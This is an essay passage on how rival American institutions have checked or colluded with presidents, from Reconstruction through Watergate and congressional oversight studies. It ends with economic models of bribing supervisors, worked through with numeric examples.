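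There is also a good case that the Republicans had already half abandoned what they were giving up. President Grant had declined to send troops to Mississippi during the violent election campaign of 1875. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out federal convictions arising from a massacre of Black citizens in Louisiana. Meanwhile, House Democrats were refusing to fund the army unless it stopped propping up Republican governments in the South. The House was using the power of the purse as designed, to check an executive that was using soldiers to protect people's rights.

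Some federal protection survived the settlement. When Democrats won both houses and attached repeals of the election-enforcement laws to spending bills in 1879, Hayes vetoed the bills. In 1890 the House voted 155 to 149 for a new bill to put elections under federal supervision. The bill died in the Senate the following January, when several western Republicans who cared more about silver currency joined the Democrats in setting it aside. Southern states were by then writing new constitutions to keep Black citizens from voting. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to order relief for Black voters in Alabama and advised them to seek it from the political branches.

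### One-party states inside a democracy

*Paths Out of Dixie* (Mickey 2015) describes the eleven states of the old Confederacy from the 1890s as authoritarian enclaves, in each of which the Democratic Party and the state government had effectively merged. Party leaders restricted the vote, harassed opponents and used state violence to maintain white supremacy and a supply of cheap farm labour. They fended off outsiders through their influence in Congress and the national party, helped by what Mickey calls "national indifference". Scalawag's (2015) review of the book emphasises that one-party rule made the region so valuable to national Democrats that they left it alone.

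Under this arrangement, Madison's "double security" worked against the people it was meant to protect. The states could resist the federal government, and their representatives in Congress could keep it from acting. The House passed anti-lynching bills in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators blocked all three.

William Riker, another political scientist, drew a harsh conclusion in *Federalism: Origin, Operation, Significance* (1964). He argued that the main beneficiaries of American federalism had been white southerners, whom it left free to oppress Black people, and that anyone who disapproved of racism should disapprove of federalism. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, sets out his test for when a minority should get to make its own policy:

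U + D + E ≤ 0

U is the value of having one rule for everybody, which grows when one region's policy affects people elsewhere. D is the burden of deciding centrally, and E is the burden of enforcing the decision on a resisting minority. Both are entered as negative numbers. If U is 5, D is −2 and E is −4, the total is −1 and the matter should stay with the states. But E becomes more negative as local rulers resist more fiercely, so white southerners' determination to keep segregation would count as a reason to let them keep it. Riker avoids this result only by first asking whose freedom is at stake.

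Defenders of federalism reply that northern states gave Black Americans limited freedom when national policy gave them less. Had Congress controlled every sheriff and jail in 1850, slaveholders would have recovered many more than seventy people. New York banned racial discrimination in employment in 1945, nineteen years before Congress did. These gains were real, but they do not overturn Riker's judgement of the years from 1890 to 1965, when far more Black Americans lived under the power of southern states than under New York's protection. His broader claim about federalism is weaker, because the enclaves depended on votes in Congress as well as on state autonomy. The public's view seems to have been closer to Riker's. According to *On the Decline of Federalism*, Americans came to think less of federalism partly because they associated state sovereignty with resistance to integration.

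The enclaves lost their protection gradually. The Supreme Court ended whites-only Democratic primaries in 1944, and Black activists used this and later rulings to force open state politics. In 1962 it took 31,000 federal troops to restore order after a riot over one Black student's admission to the University of Mississippi. South Carolina avoided a riot at Clemson a few months later, and Mickey notes that President Kennedy discussed doubling the state's defence contracts. The parties then agreed again, this time to protect the people their earlier agreements had abandoned. In 1964 the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end a southern filibuster against the Civil Rights Act, with 27 of its 33 Republicans joining 44 Democrats. The Voting Rights Act followed in 1965, and within two years registration among eligible Black citizens in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent.

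### Bargain, belief or indifference

When rivals don't challenge each other, it is hard to tell from outside whether they struck a bargain, shared a belief or didn't care, which is partly why historians still argue about 1877. A bargain should leave traces, because each side gives up something it would otherwise have kept, the concessions depend on one another, and a side that is cheated has reason to retaliate. People who share a belief would have acted alike without ever talking, and should change course when the evidence changes. Indifferent officials hold short debates and keep thin records, and they tend to start paying attention when the people affected gain votes or powerful allies.

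By these tests 1877 was a mixture. The meetings and the cabinet post suggest an exchange, but Hayes did not send the troops back when the Democrats failed to deliver the speakership, and the army had been withdrawing from southern politics for years before anyone met at the hotel. A clearer case of exchange came in the 1930s. Walter White, who led the country's largest civil rights organisation, recalled President Franklin Roosevelt explaining that he could not back an anti-lynching bill because southern committee chairmen would block the rest of his program. Neither side needed a written agreement, because each knew what the other could withhold. Black southerners suffered the consequences, and most of them could not vote against either side.

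The remedy also depends on why the rivals agreed. Publicity can wreck a secret deal, but it does little about an error that everybody sincerely shares. That calls for an independent source of facts. Neither remedy helps much if the officials know what is happening and do not care.

### Internment, 1942

On February 19, 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. A month later, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's exclusion orders. Both houses passed the law by voice vote, so there is no count of the votes. Senator Robert Taft called it the sloppiest criminal law he had ever seen, but let it pass. The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and held most of them in camps. California's governor and attorney general, who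 might have objected on their residents' behalf, supported the removal.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans in 1943, and upheld their exclusion from the West Coast by 6 to 3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). By then Roosevelt had appointed or promoted eight of the nine justices, two of whom dissented. On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also ruled unanimously that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it conceded. The government had announced the end of mass exclusion the day before.

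Most of the officials involved probably believed there was a danger. But they relied for their facts on the army, whose commander on the West Coast claimed that Japanese Americans had been signalling to enemy ships. Justice Department lawyers had reports contradicting this and drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court. After the War Department objected, the lawyers' superiors weakened it. All three branches reached the same conclusion, but Congress and the Court added almost no independent evidence to the executive's.

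Hawaii is the best test of how far fear of sabotage explains the policy. It was much closer to Japan than the mainland was, and more than a third of its people were of Japanese descent, but the authorities there interned fewer than 2,000 of them. Hawaii's economy could not run without their labour. In California, white farmers competed with Japanese American farmers, and a growers' lobbyist told a magazine in 1942 that his members wanted these competitors gone. The immigrants could not become citizens and most of their children were too young to vote, so politicians risked little by removing them. In 1983 a federal commission blamed racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership, and in 1988 Congress apologised and granted each survivor $20,000.

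### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On August 4, 1964, the navy reported that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers, two days after a real attack on one of them. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to approve "all necessary measures" against further aggression. On August 7 the House agreed, 416 to 0, and the Senate, 88 to 2. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, concluded in a study released in 2005 that the agency's staff had presented its intercepts selectively to make it appear that the attack had happened.

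Congress was again relying on the executive for its facts, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave senators a misleading account of what the navy knew about South Vietnamese raids nearby. But some legislators could have found out more. Wayne Morse of Oregon, one of the two dissenters, had a tip from the Pentagon and urged his colleagues to ask for the ships' logs. William Fulbright, who managed the resolution in the Senate, trusted Johnson and wanted to help him against a more hawkish Republican, Barry Goldwater, in the November election. Goldwater supported the resolution too, so a senator who voted no could expect trouble from both parties.

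Many senators thought they were endorsing a limited response. Johnson used the resolution to fight a war, and American forces in Vietnam grew from about 23,000 at the end of 1964 to more than 500,000 in 1968. Fulbright changed his mind and held televised hearings against the war in 1966, which suggests that his earlier support more likely came from a mistaken belief than from a bargain. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971, after most of the war's roughly 58,000 American deaths and a far larger number of Vietnamese deaths. Both senators who had voted against the resolution lost their seats in 1968.

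### Court-packing, 1937

A president's own party sometimes stops him. In 1935 and 1936 the Supreme Court struck down several of Roosevelt's main economic laws. He then won 46 of the 48 states, and in February 1937 he asked Congress to let him appoint up to six extra justices, one for each justice over seventy who declined to retire. Democrats held 76 of the 96 Senate seats.

They defeated the plan anyway. Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat who had supported much of the New Deal, led the opposition, while most Republicans kept quiet so as not to rally Democrats around the president. The Judiciary Committee rejected the bill by 10 to 8, and seven of the ten were Democrats. Roosevelt had reportedly promised a considerable reward, the next vacancy on the Court, to Joseph Robinson, the majority leader who was collecting votes for him. But Robinson died in July, and on July 22 the Senate sent the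 bill back to committee by 70 to 20.

Senators could also now defeat the plan and protect the Court's independence without giving up the New Deal. Since March the Court had upheld a minimum-wage law and the main federal labour law, both by 5 to 4, and one of Roosevelt's opponents on the bench had announced his retirement. These changes left Roosevelt with much less reason to insist on the plan, though the plan cannot have caused the minimum-wage ruling, because the justices had voted on that case privately in December.

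Some senators cared about judicial independence, and some southerners feared that a remade Court would rule against segregation. Roosevelt could not easily punish either group. In 1938 he campaigned against several conservative Democrats in their primaries, but Walter George of Georgia and Ellison Smith of South Carolina both won. They were safe because they represented one-party states that kept most Black citizens from voting.

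## 1973–2016: Whether branches or parties check the president

Roosevelt's own party stopped his court plan, but the best-known check on an American president came from a Congress that the other party controlled. In June 1972, burglars paid by President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and Nixon helped hide the campaign's role. He was a Republican, and Democrats held both houses of Congress throughout his presidency.

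### Watergate and the intelligence agencies

In February 1973 the Senate voted 77 to 0 to have a committee of four Democrats and three Republicans, chaired by Sam Ervin of North Carolina, investigate Watergate. The Senate also had some leverage over the prosecution, because Nixon needed it to confirm a new attorney general that spring. Before confirming Elliot Richardson, it made him promise to appoint an independent special prosecutor. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a law professor.

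Donald Sanders, a Republican lawyer on the committee's staff, asked the question that led a White House aide to reveal that Nixon recorded his conversations. But Fred Thompson, the committee's chief Republican lawyer, warned the White House that the committee knew. In October Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss Cox for demanding the recordings, and Richardson resigned instead. Another official dismissed Cox, but the next prosecutor kept up the demand. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to comply, with three of his own appointees among the eight justices who took part.

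Three days later the House Judiciary Committee voted 27 to 11 to approve an article of impeachment for obstructing justice. All 21 Democrats and 6 of the 17 Republicans voted for it. Ten of the Republicans opposed every article until August 5, when the White House released a recording of Nixon agreeing to have the CIA block the FBI's investigation. All ten then said they would vote to impeach, and Nixon resigned on August 9.

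Party explains much of this. Most Republicans on the committee defended Nixon until the evidence made that impossible. By then about a quarter of the public approved of him and elections were three months away, so they also had party reasons to abandon him. Party is less able to explain the six Republicans who voted against him in July, because they voted before hearing the recording.

Congress also took back some power. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricted the president's ability to withhold money Congress had appropriated, which Nixon had done on a large scale. Other laws capped campaign contributions, kept Nixon's papers and tapes in government custody, and put inspectors general in a dozen federal agencies. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 let a panel of judges appoint special prosecutors, to make it harder for a president to have one fired, as Nixon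 had done with Cox.

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans inside the United States. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up another committee, with six Democrats and five Republicans, chaired by Frank Church of Idaho. The committee found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail for twenty years, that the National Security Agency had collected copies of millions of international telegrams, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. Two of the Republicans refused to sign the final report. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and in 1978 Congress required court approval for much of the national security wiretapping inside the country.

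In *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, Light (2013) treats the Church inquiry as a model, though he notes that some people think it weakened the intelligence agencies. He also thinks the timing helped. President Johnson and J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI for decades, were dead, and Nixon had resigned, so the committee could examine what presidents had wanted without interference from the White House.

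*There is no separation of powers without divided government* (Drutman, 2018) adds the Iran-Contra hearings of 1987 to the list. Democrats in Congress were again investigating a Republican administration, this time Reagan's, which had secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to support Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had refused to fund. Drutman claims that none of these checks would have happened under unified government.

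That may be right about these three, but divided government was not enough by itself. The mail and telegram programs both ran through the last six years of Eisenhower's presidency and the first four of Nixon's without a serious inquiry, although Democrats controlled Congress both times. Congress had the motive and the legal power to investigate, but most members did not know about the abuse until a newspaper reported it, and the few senior members who oversaw the agencies asked few questions.

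### Separation of parties

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made the general case in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. They argued that the same Constitution produces strong checks under divided government and weak ones under unified government, because voters judge members of Congress largely by their party, and the president does most to define what a party stands for. According to the Law School Magazine, they observed that one party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832, which would make weak checks the norm.

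Levinson and Pildes did not expect judges to check the president when Congress failed to. Courts usually uphold what a president does with Congress's approval, and a friendly Congress gives approval easily. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court relied on a broadly worded resolution from September 2001 to allow military detention. They concluded that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary". This goes a little too far, because in June 2006, the month their article appeared, the Court ruled 5 to 3 that President George W. Bush's military tribunals were unlawful, although Republicans held both Congress and the presidency. But Congress authorised new tribunals within four months, which is much closer to what Levinson and Pildes would have predicted.

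One of their remedies was to give the minority party subpoena power and similar tools when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. Germany's constitution similarly requires the Bundestag, the lower house, to open an inquiry whenever a quarter of its members demand one. When the two largest parties governed together after 2013, the opposition held only a fifth of the seats, so the Bundestag temporarily lowered the threshold to let the opposition still demand inquiries. The United States has a much weaker provision, a 1928 law that lets seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency. Administrations have resisted such requests, and the courts have never finally settled whether the members can enforce them.

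Another remedy is to loosen the parties, so that more members feel free to defy a president of their own party. But those members would also be freer to block budget deals that their leaders support. *The Decline of American Government* blames the paralysis of Congress more on fragmentation inside the parties than on the distance between them. It gives the example of a government shutdown and a near default on the national debt, when party leaders could not persuade their own factions to accept deals the leaders thought necessary.

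Some critics thought Levinson and Pildes had not blamed Congress enough. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts that parties do much of the checking, but calls it a breakdown of the system when members defend Congress only against presidents of the other party. The legal blog Balkinization (2006) discussed a plea by the newspaper columnist David Broder for "men and women committed to Congress as an institution". *Putting Separation of Powers into Practice* (2007) blames Congress's passivity partly on institutional lethargy and individuals' obsession with power. Pildes answered that urging members to be more responsible achieves little while their incentives stay the same. He seems right about most members, but urging them takes little effort, and a few independent committee chairs can matter a lot.

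The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the article important but possibly overstated. His example was Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who was trying to protect Congress's power from a Republican president. Specter had no notable success, so the example gives Madison's view little support. In *The Merits of Faction*, Elinson objects that divided government has not led to any sustained defence of Congress's powers either, because a divided majority struggles to act against a president of the other party. He adds that disagreement within a party can stop Congress from approving what that party's president wants. He draws on the impeachments of Bill Clinton and Donald Trump and on attempts to reform immigration, health care and pensions.

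### Counting investigations

Levinson and Pildes's argument implies that Congress should investigate more when the other party holds the White House, but David Mayhew had already found little difference in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He counted investigations of alleged executive misconduct that reached the front page of the New York Times on at least 20 days. Between 1946 and 1990, they were about as common under unified government as under divided government. In 1954, for example, Republican Senator Joseph McCarthy was accusing the army of sheltering communists while a Republican was president.

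Mayhew's threshold includes only the most publicized investigations, so later researchers used broader measures. For *Divided We Quarrel* (2009), David Parker and Matthew Dull collected just over a thousand investigative hearings from 1947 to 2004. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, they found more and longer investigations under divided government, but only in the House. Popular presidents also faced fewer investigations. In a later study of House committees, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (2013), they found more investigations by partisan committees and fewer by committees that mainly distribute benefits.

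The Iran-Contra inquiry shows the same contrast between the houses. All six House Republicans on it signed a report defending the president, while three of the five Republican senators signed the majority's critical report. Partisan investigation is easier in the House because a majority there can do most things without the minority's help, and the motive is stronger because every member faces voters within two years. In *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, Lowande and Peck (2015) offer some support for the point about voters. They found that the direct election of senators, introduced in 1913, made the Senate substantially more inclined to investigate.

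In the longest count, Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler identified every congressional investigation of the executive from 1898 to 2014, covering nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, they report that Congress investigated more under divided government throughout, but the difference was largest when the parties were far apart, from 1898 to 1936 and again after 1980. In between, conservative southern Democrats often voted with Republicans, and Democratic chairs held hostile investigations of Democratic administrations, as Martin Dies and Howard Smith did with New Deal agencies.

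This helps reconcile the earlier studies, because most of Mayhew's years fall in the middle period. It also suggests that policy disagreement matters more than the party label. Smith investigated the federal labour board because he disliked its policies, and as a Virginia Democrat with a safe seat he could do so at little electoral risk. Committees were independent in those years partly because senior members from the one-party South seldom had to worry about losing elections. Ervin himself had spent much of his career opposing civil rights laws.

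Three periods are a small sample, though, and other things changed between them. Kriner and Schickler note that members of Congress now spend less time in committee and more on fundraising and trips home. They were also a little too pessimistic in 2017, when they complained that the Senate's inquiry into Russian interference in the 2016 election had done little. By 2020 the Republican-led Intelligence Committee had published five volumes, with support from both parties.

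A later comparison covers 2019 to 2022, when Democrats controlled the House first under Trump and then under Joe Biden. Reynolds and Maehr (2023), in *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era*, counted 405 House hearings overseeing the executive in the first two years and 323 in the second two. Their share of all hearings fell only slightly, from 22 to 19 percent. Letters to agencies fell by about two-thirds, although the pandemic had inflated the earlier number by keeping committees from meeting. Many of the later letters came from the committee investigating the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and so concerned the previous president. If the pattern holds, the Democrats who take over the House in January 2027 will investigate more than the Republicans they replace.

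Even when legislators have a motive to check the president, they need staff to act on it. Reynolds and Maehr cite research finding that the effect of divided government disappears in committees with few staff.

### Investigations under one party

The most significant investigations follow party lines less closely. Light ranked the 100 most significant federal investigations of government failures from 1945 to 2012, including some by presidential commissions. He scored each on eleven qualities, such as thoroughness, seriousness and freedom to investigate, and judged its impact separately. About 32 percent scored highly on these qualities, whether government was divided or unified. Eighteen percent had a great deal of impact under divided government, compared with 14 percent under unified government.

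His percentages imply that about 63 of the 100 began under divided government, which covered roughly 58 percent of those years, so the difference is small. But Light chose investigations that he considered significant, so his list cannot show which ones a friendly Congress never opened. Many of them also did little to check a president. For example, Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, began a highly rated investigation of the tobacco industry under unified government in 1993. Disasters such as the September 11 attacks force an inquiry whoever is in power, while a friendly Congress can more easily ignore less visible misconduct. Light describes recent Congresses as more compliant under unified government.

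MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found a different exception in hearings from 1947 to 2010. In the first two years of unified government after a period of divided government, each chamber held about 85 more days of oversight hearings a year than in later years of unified government, an increase of 28 percent. This made the level of oversight statistically indistinguishable from that under divided government. The increase was larger when the other party had held the presidency for longer. Their model predicts about 450 hearing days a year in the House after a single term in opposition, and more than 625 after twelve years.

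MacDonald and McGrath think committees use these hearings to undo the previous president's policies with the new president's help. Under Ronald Reagan, for example, an appointee at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission cut back enforcement without any change in the law. Once Clinton took office in 1993, Democratic committees could press for more enforcement and expect the agency to agree. They also found that committees in this position concentrate on agencies that share their views.

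So the evidence contradicts the idea that Congress does nothing under unified government, but it gives little support to Madison's theory that the branches would check each other. A committee that helps a new president reverse the last one's decisions is not restraining the current president. Simple counts of hearings don't distinguish between helping a president in this way and restraining him, and they don't show whether hearings restrain anyone.

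### What hearings cost a president

In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) tried to measure how congressional investigations affect the president's popularity. A president can veto a law but not an investigation, and the publicity gives the committee chair who leads one a reason to do the work rather than leave it to others. If the hearings make the president less popular, the president has less leverage on other matters.

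They searched summaries of congressional hearings from 1953 to 2006 and found 3,507 that contained a specific allegation of misconduct by someone in the executive branch. Another 9,761 were routine oversight. They then compared the number of investigative hearing days each month with the president's approval rating, allowing for consumer confidence, major events, war casualties, the early months of a new administration, and differences between presidents.

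Unpopular presidents attract investigations, so a month with low approval and many hearings might mean that the hearings hurt the president, or that Congress attacked a president who was already weak. To separate the two, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session that month as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of hearings but has no other effect on approval. They first predicted hearing days from session days and the other factors, then tested whether approval was lower when the predicted number was higher. Since a president's unpopularity should not determine the congressional calendar, the prediction should leave out any hearings that low approval caused.

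Their main result, with the other factors left out, is:

Approval this month = 0.86 × approval last month − 0.13 × days of investigative hearings

The president therefore loses about 2.5 points when hearing days go from none to 20 in a month, about as much as from a large fall in consumer confidence. Most of each month's loss carries over into the next, so the equation implies a loss of roughly 15 points after a year with 20 hearing days every month. Routine oversight had no effect. The estimates were similar before and after 1974, and under unified and divided government, though the second comparison is too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference.

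The instrument is only partly convincing. Session days predict hearings, but it is hard to believe that they affect approval only through hearings. While Congress is sitting, its members attack the president on the floor, block nominations and fight over the budget. During a recess the president has less competition for attention. Some of the damage that Kriner and Schickler attribute to investigations could come from these quarrels. MacDonald and McGrath found that routine oversight also rises with session days, but this is a smaller problem, since routine oversight did not seem to hurt presidents. The bias could also run the other way, because Congress can make a president popular by passing popular laws. On balance the estimate is probably too high, though nobody can say by how much, since the data cannot be used to test whether the calendar has other effects.

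Kriner and Schickler also ran an experiment, which does not depend on the timing of events. In April 2011 they showed 1,167 American adults, recruited online, a mock newspaper story about new rules on greenhouse gases. One group read only that the Obama administration was preparing the rules. Others also read that a Democratic Senate committee, a Republican House committee, or "some political observers" had accused the administration of abusing its regulatory powers.

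In the first group, 48 percent approved of Obama, as did 47 percent of those who read about the unnamed observers. Approval was 8 points lower than in the first group among those who read about the Democratic committee and 5.5 points lower among those who read about the Republican one, although the second difference could more easily be due to chance. Democrats' approval did not change when Republicans made the accusation. The participants' median age was 28, and only 16 percent were Republicans. They gave their opinion immediately after reading, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

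Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, and their results agree. Investigations probably reduce support for presidents somewhat, and an accusation from the president's own party probably reduces it more. Neither method shows that a president then behaves better. Kriner and Schickler themselves mention a study that found the Iran-Contra investigation had only limited effects on Reagan's policy in Central America. The experiment also suggests that an accusation can reduce support without being true, since the one it used was invented.

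### Real abuse and manufactured scandal

A party that benefits from accusing the president will make some accusations that are not worth making. Parker describes "fishing" expeditions meant to embarrass the administration under divided government, and less interest in investigating under unified government. The same partisan motives can thus lead Congress to pursue trivial charges against a president of the opposing party and overlook serious ones against a president of the majority's own party.

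In the best-known example, Waxman told the House in 2005 that its Armed Services Committee had heard only five hours of testimony on Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused prisoners. He said the House had taken 140 hours of testimony on whether Clinton had improperly used the White House Christmas card list. Republicans controlled the House both times, but Clinton was a Democrat and George W. Bush, the president during the Abu Ghraib scandal, was a Republican.

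Waxman was a Democrat making a case against Republicans, and he picked his comparison to suit it. Hours of testimony are a crude measure of effort, and he was talking only about the House. In the Senate, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee had Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld answering questions in public within ten days of the first photographs. But 140 hours of testimony about a Christmas card list is difficult to defend, and the photographs had made Abu Ghraib unusually hard to ignore. Kriner and Schickler point out that Republican chairs refused nearly all Democratic requests for formal investigations of waste and abuse in the Iraq war.

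Some partisan investigations do find real misconduct. Republicans investigating Operation Fast and Furious exposed a false statement to Congress. In 1995 the new Republican majority went looking for anything damaging about Clinton's administration, and Light gives the resulting inquiry into Clinton's conduct 2 points out of 11. Prosecutors spent years investigating the Clintons' investment in a property company called Whitewater and charged neither of them. Clinton's misconduct was real but had little to do with the powers of his office. He gave false testimony about his relationship with a White House intern, and a federal judge held him in contempt for it. The House impeached him in 1998, almost entirely on party lines, and the Senate acquitted him.

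An investigation can also find something it was not looking for. In 2012 militants killed four Americans in Benghazi, Libya, and Republicans accused Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, of failing to protect them and misleading the public. The Republican-led House Intelligence Committee rejected several of the main accusations in 2014. By then the House had created another committee to investigate the attack. It spent more than two years and about $7 million and found no new evidence of wrongdoing by Clinton, though its requests for documents helped reveal that she had used a private email server for official business. In 2015 Kevin McCarthy, the second-ranking House Republican, boasted on television that the committee had damaged her standing in the polls.

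The worst investigations have harmed people outside government. Light's example is the House inquiry of 1947 into communists in Hollywood. Ten film-makers went to prison for refusing to answer questions about their politics, and the studios would not employ them. Republicans controlled that Congress under a Democratic president, so the branches were rivals, but their rivalry did not protect the people the committee questioned. The chairman, J. Parnell Thomas, later went to prison for taking kickbacks and served his sentence in the same prison as two of the ten.

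Light advises investigators to concentrate on failures of policy and procedure, because investigations of personal misconduct seldom produce much besides harassment and the occasional resignation. This is good advice for improving government, but it would have been poor advice in 1973, when the misconduct reached the president and included obstruction of justice. Light also thinks that Congress may be losing its skill at finding facts, as chairs serve shorter terms and staff have less time, and that it is easier to start with somebody to blame. This concern applies to both kinds of investigation.

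Congress had tried to take part of the job of checking the president away from the parties by letting judges appoint special prosecutors. Republicans came to hate the law after Lawrence Walsh spent six years on Iran-Contra under it, and Democrats came to hate it after Kenneth Starr investigated Clinton. In 1999 even Starr advised against renewing it, and Congress let it expire. Both parties had learned what such a prosecutor could do to their own president, and both expected to hold the presidency again. There is little sign that they struck a bargain to end the law.

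## 1986–2013: Models of when rivals check and when they collude

The historical record often shows that rivals failed to check one another, but seldom shows what it would have cost to buy them off. Economists studied that question with models, in which they replace a messy situation with a few exact assumptions and work out what follows. The first models were about companies, but they are relevant to a gap in Madison's theory, since he said little about what stops office-holders from paying their rivals not to check them.

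### The price of a supervisor's silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published in a journal in 1986) describes an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The owner cannot tell whether the worker's job is hard or easy. If it is easy, the worker can meet the owner's targets with little effort and would rather the owner not find out. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of which it is, and can hide that proof but not forge it. So when the supervisor learns that the job is easy, the worker has a reason to pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

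The supervisor stays honest only if the reward for reporting is at least as large as what a bribe would deliver. Let R be what silence is worth to the worker, W the supervisor's reward for reporting, and k the share of a bribe that reaches the supervisor. The worker will pay at most R, so the supervisor reports when

W ≥ kR

If silence is worth 100 to the briber and half of any bribe is lost on the way, the owner has to offer the supervisor a reward of at least 50 for reporting. The lost share, 1 − k, is the cost of collusion, which comes from secrecy, mistrust, haggling and the risk of exposure. In Tirole's first version, rewards were a problem because the supervisor disliked risk and the rewards depended on what an inquiry happened to find. Tirole's 1992 model instead assumed that a fixed share of any bribe is lost. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design*, a 2004 paper,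 connects the two versions and finds that the lost share varies with the size of the stake, so using a single value of k is a simplification.

In government, the voters are the owner, the president is the worker, and a committee chair is the supervisor. Voters cannot pay the chair for each scandal uncovered, so the reward is publicity, votes or a better job. Harry Truman was not well known outside Missouri until 1941, when he began leading a Senate inquiry into waste in war production. Three years later the Democrats nominated him for vice president, although he had investigated a Democratic administration.

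A worker can also pay the supervisor not to investigate. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and found that the owner can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Congressional investigations are rarely cheap and often find nothing, so this kind of collusion is a greater danger in Congress. A committee chair who agrees not to investigate also leaves less evidence than one who buries a finding, because there is no finding to leak.

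### Silencing several rivals

The following example, with invented numbers, applies a simplified version of Tirole's condition to several supervisors. Suppose a president commits an abuse worth R = 100 to him. Three rivals know about it, say a House committee chair, a Senate committee chair and a state attorney general. Any of them could expose it alone and would gain W = 20 by doing so.

Each rival therefore wants to receive at least 20 for keeping quiet. If only half of every side payment arrives, so that k = 0.5, the president has to spend 40 on each of them and 120 on all three. The abuse is worth only 100, so he makes no deal. For n rivals, silence costs

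nW/k

and a deal pays only when this is less than R. The two are equal when k = nW/R, which here is 60/100, or 0.6. If k rises to 0.8, silencing all three costs 75, and the president and his rivals have 25 left to divide.

| Case | Cost of silence at k = 0.5 | A deal pays when k is above |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals, each gaining 20 from exposure | 120 | 0.6 |
| Two rivals, each gaining 20 | 80 | 0.4 |
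| Four rivals, each gaining 20 | 160 | 0.8 |
| Three rivals, each gaining 10 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Three rivals, each gaining 30 | 180 | 0.9 |

With six rivals, the deal would fail even if every payment arrived in full. An extra rival adds to what the president must pay only if that rival would gain by exposing the president. Under unified government, both committee chairs belong to the president's party and may gain nothing from a scandal, or lose by it. If so, the president has to pay off only the attorney general, for 40. AI could change these calculations by raising k, if it made deals easier to find and keep, or by changing W.

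The calculation also assumes that any one rival can expose the abuse alone. If it took all three acting together, the president would need to buy only one of them, which would again cost 40. In an impeachment trial, for example, a president who has 34 senators does not need to pay the other 66.

Peru offers unusually good evidence on this point because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence service in the 1990s, kept records of his bribes to judges, legislators and television owners. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido studied these records and found that a typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. Montesinos needed only a majority in the legislature, so he could replace any one legislator with another, but a single television channel could inform the whole country. In September 2000 a small cable channel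 he had not bribed broadcast a video of him paying an opposition congressman, and Fujimori lost power within three months.

Montesinos's cash payments are a poor guide to side payments elsewhere. A president who endorses a senator for re-election may give up very little, while the senator gains a great deal. Then k is greater than 1, and the model predicts a deal in situations where cash would fail. But nW/k is only the least the giver must give up. Each of the three rivals can wreck the deal, so each can hold out for most of the surplus, and they may fail to agree on how to divide it.

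Outside groups can act as additional rivals. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, compared two rules for setting a regulated company's prices when the regulator may side with the company. The better rule depends on how wasteful collusion is and how well advocacy groups can watch the regulator. A public hearing gives those groups a chance to object before a decision is final. In the worked example, a newspaper or campaign group with its own proof would be a fourth rival and raise the price to 160.

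### Keeping supervisors apart

Adding supervisors can make collusion harder in another way, if each has only part of the information. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied a government that splits the supervision of a company among several regulators, none of whom is especially public-spirited.

Suppose a company hides two facts from the government, that its fuel is cheap and that its labour is cheap. Keeping both facts secret is worth 90 to the company, and keeping only one secret is worth 30 (these numbers are again illustrative). A single regulator with proof of both can demand up to 90 for silence. If none of a bribe's value is lost in the transfer, the government has to offer that regulator 90 for an honest report.

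Now suppose one regulator studies fuel and another studies labour, and neither knows what the other has found. If the labour regulator has found nothing, the fuel regulator's silence is worth 60 to the company, since it raises the value of its secrets from 30 to 90. If the labour regulator is about to report, the fuel regulator's silence is worth only 30. A fuel regulator who wants to be sure the company accepts can therefore ask for no more than 30, and so can the labour regulator. In symbols, with V₁ as the value of one secret and V₂ as the value of both, the government has to offer

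- kV₂ to one regulator who has proof of both facts, or
- k times the smaller of V₁ and V₂ − V₁ to each of two separate regulators.

With k = 1, two honest reports now cost the government 60 instead of 90.

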